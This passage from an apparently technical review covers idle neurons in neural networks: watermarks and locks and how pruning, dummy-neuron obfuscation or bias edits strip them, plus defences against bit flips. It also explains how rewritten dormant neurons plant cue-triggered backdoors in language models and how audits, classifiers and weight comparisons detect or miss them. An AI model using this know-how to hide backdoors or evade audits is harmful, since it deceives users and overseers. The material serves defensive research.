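*Immunization of Pruning Attack in DNN Watermarking Using Constant Weight Code* (2021) likewise says that pruning easily removes or alters a mark in the less important weights. The crucial question in *ROSE* (2022), a watermarking scheme for image classifiers, is whether removing the mark leaves the model useless.

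An owner might keep the neurons idle and repeat the message to protect it against deletion. If each bit is stored in seven dead neurons and the opponent deletes a random half of all dead neurons, a given bit loses every copy with probability 1/128, so nearly the whole message survives. The 2021 paper also uses codes to protect the message, and treats pruning as a channel that erases some of the symbols. But no code can recover the message if the opponent deletes every dead neuron.

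Another way to hide the neurons is to make them fire on ordinary text without contributing anything useful. A firing count then no longer detects them, but ablation does, and deleting them still doesn't hurt the model's performance.

A neuron that fires rarely but does something useful is harder to remove without harming the model. Suppose the mark sits in neurons that the model uses only for Thai. An opponent who looks for dead neurons using only English text will delete them and damage the model's Thai. That damage matters only to an opponent who cares about Thai, and adding Thai text to the scan avoids it. The protection also comes entirely from the work the neurons do, so they are not really idle.

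Marks spread through working weights survive pruning better. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) set randomly chosen weights in the marked layer of two image classifiers to zero. Detection of the mark stayed near 100% while the classifiers' performance fell. The ROSE experiments also pruned at random, at rates up to 99%, and only extreme rates clearly removed the mark. Random pruning affects working and idle weights alike, so these results don't support confining a mark to idle ones.

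A thief can also write a rival message into the same dead neurons, and then both the owner and the thief can point to a mark. If the owner writes a different serial number into the dead neurons of each customer's copy, two customers can compare their files and see exactly which weights differ. A serial number can still identify a customer who leaks the file unchanged, which may be reason enough to include one.

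### Fine-tuning, compression and accidental triggers

Ordinary use can also destroy the mechanism, most commonly through fine-tuning. Idle ReLU neurons have an advantage here. While a neuron stays silent on the new training data, only weight decay changes it, and decay preserves the signs of its weights, so a message stored in the signs survives.

This advantage is limited because many current models use smooth activations, which can let training change an idle neuron's weights. Fine-tuning also changes the layers below, which can make a silent neuron start firing. The neuron then trains like any other and adds its output to ordinary answers.

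Most measurements of how well watermarks survive fine-tuning cover marks that a whole network learns. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, compared five black-box schemes on CIFAR-10. Each trained an image classifier to give chosen labels to 200 trigger images, and none reserved idle neurons for the watermark. The triggers were pictures with added noise, pictures with text on them, unrelated photographs of house numbers, or pictures altered to fool a classifier. Ngo and colleagues trained on 70% of the remaining images, then fine-tuned on the other 30% for 50 epochs (passes through the data) at three learning rates.

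Accuracy on the triggers fell during fine-tuning for all five schemes, and no scheme was consistently the most durable. The test was mild because the new images came from the same dataset as the old ones. A customer who adapts a model to a different task would change it more.

Some of the marks came back when Ngo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned models on the original training images, without any triggers. Trigger accuracy recovered to as much as 100%. Recovery was most reliable for the house numbers and after fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. With text overlays it was weak, and accuracy sometimes fell further. They attribute the recovery to gentle fine-tuning leaving the weights near the solution that contained the mark, so that retraining on the old data moves them back toward it. Neurons that have been deleted cannot be recovered this way.

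Compression threatens idle neurons more directly. Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least, so a customer who only wants a faster model may remove the watermark without knowing it was there. Distillation, which trains a new model to copy the old one's answers, also loses the watermark, because neurons that are silent on the inputs used for copying don't affect those answers.

An unusual input can also set the mechanism off by accident. Even if the neurons stay silent on 100,000 test documents, the 3/N bound allows up to 300 false triggers a day in a service that handles 10 million documents of the same kind daily. Few people will notice if each one adds a strange word to an answer, but if each one locks the model or shuts the service down, the false triggers will do more harm than most thefts of the model would.

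### When idle neurons hide a mark

White-box schemes usually write their marks into a whole layer, which makes the marks hard to prune away. But these schemes rely on the layer having the expected number of neurons in the expected order, and an attacker can exploit this with idle neurons. The earliest such scheme, for example, averages the filters of one layer into a vector w, multiplies it by a secret matrix X and reads each bit from the sign of the result.

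Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, broke this assumption by adding what they call dummy neurons, which leave the network's output unchanged on every input. The simplest have all-zero input or output weights. Others fire normally:

- Copies of a neuron cancel out if their output weights sum to zero. Two copies with output weights 0.4 and −0.4 contribute nothing together.
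- A working neuron can be split into copies that share its output weight. One with weight 2 becomes two with weights 1.3 and 0.7.

The neurons in both groups would count as alive if judged by how often they fire, although the layer doesn't need the added ones. Yan and colleagues also shuffled and rescaled the neurons, which doesn't change the output either.

An attack that adds neurons to a network targeted nine published watermarking schemes. In an image classifier carrying the earliest scheme, adding fewer than 5% more neurons raised the share of misread watermark bits above 50%, which is no better than chance, while accuracy stayed at 91.55%. The other schemes failed in much the same way, although one that stores a QR code in the pattern of pruned weights held up better once the extraction code could handle a layer of the wrong size. The attack needed no training, no data and no knowledge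 of the watermark.

Removing the dummy neurons did not restore the watermarks. Yan and colleagues merged all neurons whose input weights were proportional and dropped any whose output weights then summed to zero. This eliminated the dummy neurons, but between 52% and 62% of the watermark bits were still wrong, because the watermark reader had no information about how the attacker had rescaled the remaining weights. They argue that an owner who still has the original model could use it to restore the order and scale.

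In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the clean-up. Their method runs test inputs through the suspect network, finds neurons whose activations are proportional to one another, merges or drops them, and adjusts every later layer to match. They tested it on four image networks trained on handwritten digits, with nine watermarking schemes and five versions of the attack. The attacks had left 38% to 63% of the watermark bits matching. After the clean-up, all 180 combinations returned to their pre-attack scores of 91% to 100%, usually in well under a minute.

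For those scores, Jiang and colleagues confirm each recovery by comparing the cleaned weights with the owner's unmodified copy, allowing for reordering and rescaling. Without that comparison, the scores for eight of the nine schemes are between 33% and 61%. The method also doesn't carry its corrections through attention or LayerNorm, so it doesn't extend directly to language models.

An owner normally has the original model. If the suspect model's working neurons match the original's one for one, that match shows where the suspect model came from much more convincingly than the watermark's 128 bits do, so the watermark adds little. The clean-up procedure of Yan and colleagues would also remove a mark placed in neurons with zero output weights, since it removes all such neurons along with the attacker's.

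### Marks tied to neurons the model needs

If a watermark is protected by the damage that removing it would do to the model, it belongs in neurons the model needs. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) trains a classifier to use the same internal features for the trigger images as for ordinary ones, so that removing the mark should also damage ordinary performance. It tries to avoid idle neurons. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) spreads its mark by blocking updates to random sets of neurons during training, so that no small group carries the whole mark.

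In Ngo and colleagues' comparison, the entangled scheme did best against extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy on the victim's answers. In the ResNet-18 copies, the mark survived on 65% to 69% of the triggers for three of the four trigger types, compared with 0% to 42% for the other schemes. With text overlays, the fourth type, it survived on only 8.5%. Accuracy on ordinary images was also lower, at about 82% compared with 88% for a network without a mark. Fine-tuning eroded the entangled mark too, so making a mark hard to delete doesn't protect it against every kind of removal.

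If an owner can add a watermark with almost no harm to the network's performance, a thief can usually remove it with almost no harm too. Idle neurons seem to avoid this trade-off.

### Locks

Deleting a neuron that serves as a lock may not help a thief. Suppose a model produces nonsense until a secret phrase makes one neuron fire, and that neuron's output returns the later layers to normal. The neuron looks dead without the phrase, but deleting it leaves the model locked for good.

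The thief can instead raise the neuron's bias so that it fires on every input, with no phrase needed. The thief doesn't know which neuron to choose, but the scan supplies a list of candidates, and trying 5,600 of them one at a time takes little computation. Spreading the lock over many neurons makes the search harder, but the thief can use a short training run to search for the missing signal directly. The reverse design, in which a neuron spoils the output unless the key silences it, is weaker still, because that neuron fires on all ordinary text and deleting it repairs the model.

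In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) build the lock into the whole network and use no idle neurons. The key is a small pattern of pixels derived from the user's hardware. During training, images with the pattern keep their correct labels, and those without it get random wrong ones. To test the lock, Yang and colleagues searched, as a thief might, for any pattern that restored accuracy, using the weights and labelled images but not the key. They also hardened the lock by adding random noise to the training images and taking a majority vote over noisy copies of each input. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18.

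| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 94.23% | 99.06% | 56.27% |
| Lock, with the key | 94.13% | 98.55% | 53.03% |
| Lock, no key | 6.02% | 9.40% | 5.76% |
| Lock, with the thief's pattern | 94.26% | 97.62% | 14.10% |
| Hardened lock, with the key | 78.48% | 62.75% | 18.52% |
| Hardened lock, no key | 14.34% | 14.64% | 12.18% |
| Hardened lock, with the thief's pattern | 14.18% | 14.24% | 12.86% |

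The plain lock reduced accuracy only a little for authorised users, but the search broke it completely on two of the three datasets. The hardened lock withstood the same search but reduced accuracy much more. On Tiny ImageNet, an authorised user got 18.5% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for the model without any lock.

The hardened version comes with a certificate, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer to an image stays the same under any change smaller than a certain radius. The genuine key has to change the answer, so on the images where it does, it must be at least as large as that radius. The certificate therefore can't rule out other patterns of the same size. The search for such patterns failed, but that is an experimental result, and a better search might succeed.

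The certificate also covers only changes to the image, but a thief who holds the weights can change those too. Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning with 100 images for 10 epochs, which did not unlock the model, but a thief would probably be willing to train on more images for longer.

Cryptography can make the key unforgeable. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, add a circuit alongside the classifier to check whether an input carries a valid digital signature. The watermark version changes the classifier's answer in an agreed way if the signature is valid, and otherwise leaves it alone. The lock version lets the answer through only if the signature is valid. Fine-tuning the classifier can't alter the circuit, because the two share no weights.

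That separation also makes the circuit easy to remove. Anyone with the complete model can disconnect the checker and read the classifier's answer without forging a signature. The proofs therefore cover opponents who can only send queries. Like a block of dead neurons, the watermark circuit does nothing on ordinary inputs, and its cryptographic strength doesn't make it harder to delete.

### Bait neurons and other alarms

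In the simplest alarm, the owner records the dead neurons' weights and later checks whether they have changed. This detects careless retraining of the whole model or replacement of the file, but it often misses small edits because it checks only a small part of the file.

Flipping a few bits can wreck a model. Repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as rowhammer. The DeepHammer attack used it to reduce an image classifier to random guessing in 66 seconds by flipping 13 of its 1.2 billion bits. If 13 flips landed at random in the weights of Rnj-1, about 0.8% of which belong to dead neurons, the chance that at least one hit a dead neuron would be about 10%.

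A real attack would almost never hit a dead neuron, because it picks the weights with the largest gradients, and a silent ReLU neuron's gradients are zero.

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses the link between activation and gradient the other way round, by enlarging the activations of a few chosen neurons in an image classifier. The gradients of those neurons' output weights grow in proportion, so an attacker looking for the most sensitive bits tends to choose bits in those weights. The defender checks only these bait weights, using a checksum (a short number computed from the stored values), and uses a protected backup to restore any that have changed. In a ResNet-34, the bait was about 0.5% of the weights, and checking and repairing it added 0.69 milliseconds to a 14-millisecond run.

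Unlike dead neurons, these neurons are among the most active in the network, which is why they work as bait. The defence also depends on keeping their location secret. An attacker who knows exactly which neurons are bait can avoid them, and the method then has no way to recover.

*Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, notes that randomly chosen bait may include inactive neurons and that checking only the bait misses changes elsewhere, so it also hashes the weights. *LM-Fix* (2025) uses no bait. It detects faults in any part of a language model's computation and repairs them over 100 times faster than reloading the model would.

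*Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024) uses dead neurons to defend transformers against bit flips. The developer ranks neurons by gradient and rewires some unimportant connections so that dead neurons take over part of the load of the critical ones. An attacker then finds fewer single weights whose loss would be disastrous. The rewiring slows the model down and takes extra memory, so *FaRAccel* (2025) proposes special hardware for it. This use doesn't conflict with the cost-of-removal argument, since the rewired neurons are no longer idle and deleting them would harm the model. The method limits the damage from a change but doesn't report the change, so it isn't an alarm.

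### Signing the weight file

A digital signature detects changes to a stored file better than an alarm built from dead neurons. The model's owner computes a hash of the whole file (a short string that changes if any bit of the file changes) and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check it against the signature using the owner's public key. Flipping a single bit makes this check fail, whereas checking the known values in Rnj-1's dead neurons would miss 13 random flips nine times out of ten.

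A digital signature on the model file sits outside the network, so it does not reduce accuracy, no input can trigger it, and there are no neurons to find and delete. An opponent can remove the signature, but a user who insists on a valid one will reject the file. The opponent also cannot sign an altered version without the private key.

It has limits of its own:

- It covers the file, not the copy in memory, so it can't see a bit that flips after the model has loaded. Checks during operation, such as those in LM-Fix, cover that case.
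- It fails after any change, including a customer's legitimate fine-tuning or conversion to lower precision. Each new version needs its own signature.
- It doesn't prevent copying. A thief has no reason to check the signature, and the stolen file runs just as well without it.

A signature can support an ownership claim based on the direct comparison of weights described above. The owner signs the hash at release and lodges it with a third party who records the date. In a dispute, the owner produces the original file, shows that it matches the dated hash, and compares its working neurons with those of the suspect model, allowing for reordering and rescaling. Pruning the dead neurons doesn't affect this comparison. The comparison does require access to the suspect's weights, and the owner has to show the original to whoever judges the case. It fails against a distilled copy, whose neurons were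 trained from scratch and need not match the owner's.

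## Could someone hide harmful behaviour in idle neurons, and would a check find it?

Someone could hide harmful behaviour in idle neurons, and a check that has only the suspect model sometimes finds it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras* that rewriting a few dormant neurons in a released language model can make it misbehave on a chosen cue while scoring close to the original on ordinary tests. The attacker must be able to change the weights before the user receives them, as could a stranger who uploads an altered copy of an open model or an employee of the company that built the model.

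Deleting idle neurons does little harm to a network's performance. This makes them a poor place for a watermark, but it helps a defender remove harmful behaviour hidden in them. "Idle" here means inactive on whatever clean data the defender has.

Ordinary testing doesn't help much. A backdoor stays dormant until its cue appears, so accuracy on clean test data can't reveal it (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*). Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained about 800 language models with backdoors, along with matched clean models. The backdoored models' mean accuracy over four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10%. But detecting that difference requires the matched clean model,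 which someone who has downloaded a single suspect file doesn't have.

### Deleting idle neurons, then retraining

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes an early defence that deletes idle neurons. In its scenario, a user pays an untrusted company to train a network and gets back one with a backdoor. The user runs the network on clean examples and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then delete neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy has dropped by a set amount (4% in the tests), and retrain the network briefly on clean examples.

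Retraining alone often fails because the zero-gradient trap protects any neuron that is silent on every clean example. Deletion removes exactly those neurons.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three networks. The table gives the attack's success rate, which is how often the cue produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted. For traffic signs, any wrong answer counted as a success, which is easier to achieve.

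| Network | No defence | Retraining only | Deletion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 35% | 28.8% |

With both steps, accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 points. Retraining alone removed the face network's backdoor, so that backdoor must have depended partly on weights that clean images do update. The gradient argument is therefore not fully reliable.

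The backdoors collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were deleted, and clean accuracy was still close to its starting value at that point. Language models are unlikely to have that many spare neurons in most layers, and a defender who deleted that many would harm their performance on rare inputs.

The deletion step in fine-pruning assumes that hidden and ordinary behaviour use different neurons. Liu and colleagues tested it against backdoors built to share the neurons that clean inputs use. With deletion alone, the backdoor in the face-recognition network survived until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the spoken-digit network, reducing the attack to its earlier level lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Retraining changes the shared neurons because clean examples activate them. Deletion and retraining together reduced the attacks' success rates to 0%, 0% and 36.6%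 in the three networks. All three were convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and Liu and colleagues say they can't be sure the defence works on other designs.

Fine-pruning has done less well in later tests. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared 16 defences in 122,236 experiments on image classifiers. No newer pruning method beat fine-pruning's median result, but fine-pruning had a long tail of failures, and the owner of a suspect model can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

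Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tried fine-pruning on two models that caption images and answer questions about them. They tested six attacks on each task in each model. Attack success fell below 5% in eight of the 24 combinations and stayed above 50% in twelve. In captioning, the success rate of one attack dropped to 0.59% in one model and stayed at 96.88% in the other.

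Some backdoors do not rely on idle neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. The networks learned the backdoor cue from poisoned training data, using neurons that also did ordinary work. Deleting the quietest neurons, with accuracy allowed to fall by up to 4 points, did not reliably weaken the attack, though the test left out the retraining step.

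Hughes and colleagues also pruned their language models, but they didn't choose what to remove by how idle it was. Removing half the attention heads or half the feed-forward layers reduced the hidden behaviour of answering harmful requests from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, and the models kept roughly three-quarters of their MMLU score. Another hidden behaviour, a sudden negative tone, fell from 46% to about 26%, but general ability dropped nearly as fast. At 90% pruning, the negative tone appeared more often than before pruning, at 61% to 81%, and MMLU scores fell to chance.

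Nobody has shown whether fine-pruning removes the 2026 kind of edit. Zeng and colleagues note that the edited neurons are natural candidates for deletion, but they don't show that any particular rule catches them. Fine-pruning might work, since a defender who deletes every idle neuron in a layer doesn't need to know which ones someone changed. But it would work only if the edited neurons ranked among the quietest on the defender's own text and were deleted before the accuracy limit stopped the pruning.

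### Auditing a model with no reference copy

A defender might instead look for the cue. Hughes and colleagues tried this with access to the weights and knowledge of the unwanted behaviour, but no clean copy of the model. Three methods that optimise a prompt by gradient never recovered the planted cue, and found only generic strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. A cruder method tried about 24,000 single tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each set off the behaviour. The planted cue came first in 14 of 28 setups and in the top three in 17.

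That result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Hughes and colleagues had added the planted cue to the list. A real defender would not know whether the list included the cue. If the cue were two tokens from the list, there would be 576 million candidates to test.

Zeng and colleagues looked at the weights instead. They collected 114 edited checkpoints (saved weight files) and 103 clean public ones, and had two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit each one. Each audit was a fresh session of up to two hours. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about what to look for.

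| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

A flag from Astra is useful evidence of an edit, since it flagged only one of 103 clean files. But it never cleared a file, so it can't be used to approve one. Opus 5.5 does clear files, but it cleared 47 of the 114 edited ones, so a pass from it cuts the probability of an edit by only a little more than half.

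Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), a notice for security teams, describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. The table supports that for a good share of edited files, but it doesn't justify treating a file as safe because an audit found nothing.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on five statistics of the weights, most of which measure how far the most unusual neuron stands out from the rest of its layer. They fitted it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, where it caught 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

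Two of the statistics came from watching what the AI auditors looked at, and three came from knowing how the edit works. The two from the auditors alone caught 91.4% of edited files but also flagged 32% of clean ones. Adding the other three reduced false alarms to 9.7%. Much of the classifier's precision therefore comes from knowing this particular edit. Its performance on other kinds of edit is unknown, because all the edited files in both training and testing came from one family of edits to three base models.

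### What an alarm is worth

The classifier's 9.7% false alarm rate is a bigger problem than it seems, because altered files are presumably rare. Nobody knows how rare, but suppose a site hosts 100,000 checkpoints and one in 1,000 is altered. The classifier would catch 91 of the 100 altered files, but it would also flag about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms would be real.

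Astra's flags look more reliable. By the same arithmetic, about 7% of them would be correct. But that estimate comes from one false positive in 103 files, and the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 4.5%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

Running Astra only on the files that the classifier flags would help a lot if the two made unrelated mistakes. Astra would then flag 67 of the 91 altered files and about 94 of the clean ones, so around 42% of the final alarms would be real. But the mistakes are probably related, because some of the classifier's statistics copy what AI auditors look for. Using Astra this way would also take nearly 10,000 audits of up to two hours each.

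Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce its false alarms but make it miss more edits. It would be hard to show that the reduction is large enough. If one file in 1,000 is altered, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. By the 3/N rule, confirming a rate that low would take about 3,300 clean checkpoints with no false alarms, and the test had 31.

The classifier can still be useful. It takes little compute to run, and a user with a reason to distrust a particular file starts with a probability of harmful behaviour much higher than one in 1,000. If that probability is one in ten, an alarm raises it to about one in two.

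### Comparing with the declared original

Most altered models would be copies of public models, so a defender can do much better than guess from one file. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a checkpoint with the original that its publisher names. Legitimate fine-tuning or conversion to lower precision changes weights broadly, while the 2026 edit changes a few weight vectors by a lot.

An auditor who has the original weights can measure how far each neuron has moved by dividing the length of the change in its weight vector by the length of the original vector. If honest fine-tuning moves each neuron's weights by 1% to 3%, a neuron that has moved by 100% has changed at least 33 times as much as honest fine-tuning would explain. The auditor can find it without a classifier or any knowledge of the cue.

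What counts as suspicious depends on what the publisher says they did:

- If they claim an exact copy, any difference at all is a reason to reject the file.
- If they claim a lower-precision version, the defender can run the same conversion on the original and compare the two results.
- If they claim a fine-tune, a few large outliers need an explanation. So does a file whose neurons are in a different order, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves them in place.

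Having the original model also makes it possible to remove a backdoor introduced by poisoned fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues find the main directions in which the suspect model's weights differ from the original's. They then fine-tune the original for eight steps on 64 clean examples and find the main directions of that change. Most directions match. The researchers project out of the suspect model's weights any direction that is more than 50 degrees from the clean ones.

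This brought attack success to 0% in all 24 combinations where fine-pruning had been erratic. When an attacker trained the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions, lowering the cut-off to 20 degrees still removed it. However, the method lowered the score on ordinary questions by almost nine points in one of the twelve question-answering tests. Yang and colleagues did not try it on rewritten idle neurons.

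If an insider altered the model before its first release, the public file already contains the edit, so comparing a later copy with that file will not reveal it. The developer can still compare the model with its own earlier saves. Ordinary training between two saves should not change a few neurons completely while barely moving the rest.

### Records of origin

Comparison also depends on an honest declaration of the base model, since someone who uploads an altered model could name another altered file as its base, and the two would match. A signed record of origin, or manifest, guards against this. While the signature described in the previous section covers a single file, a manifest also lists which earlier model the file came from and what each later step did to it, and the signer vouches for the whole list.

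Suppose a small company fine-tunes a public model. Its manifest lists the hash of the official release, the hash of the company's version and a description of the training in between. A user can check the company's signature, confirm that the first hash matches the original developer's file, and then run the comparison on the right pair. Zeng and colleagues point to two existing efforts: C2PA, a standard first developed for photographs and other media, and the AI Bill of Materials project of OWASP, a software-security foundation.

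A valid record doesn't show that a model is safe, because a dishonest signer can also produce valid signatures. It does add accountability and a way to reject files that have no history. Zeng and colleagues also want sites that host models to show the record and the audit status before anyone downloads a file, and note that popularity isn't evidence of safety.

### Limiting what a bad model can do

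Every check so far can miss an edit, so it also matters how much damage a model can do, especially if it is an agent that runs commands and changes files on a user's behalf. The damage from a hidden behaviour depends much more on what the agent can access than on how many neurons someone rewrote. An agent that repairs failing tests needs the code repository, but not the company's cloud passwords or production servers. If it can't reach them, a hidden instruction to use them fails.

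Zeng and colleagues recommend that a person approve consequential actions, such as running generated commands or sending data outside, before they happen. They also recommend logging commands, file changes and network connections. Unlike the weight audits, these measures don't depend on what caused the behaviour, so they also limit harm from poisoned training data or malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads. People who approve hundreds of harmless commands a day stop reading them, so approval works best when only a few kinds of action require it.

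Logs usually reveal a problem only after the fact, but they can supply the cue that the audits lack. If an agent does something inexplicable, a log that includes the text the model was reading contains the cue, even if nobody recognises it. The defender can replay that text and record every neuron's activation. A neuron that is silent on clean text and fires strongly just before the bad action is a strong candidate for the cause, and the defender can test this by deleting it and replaying the text. This requires the log to be complete and stored where the agent can't edit it.
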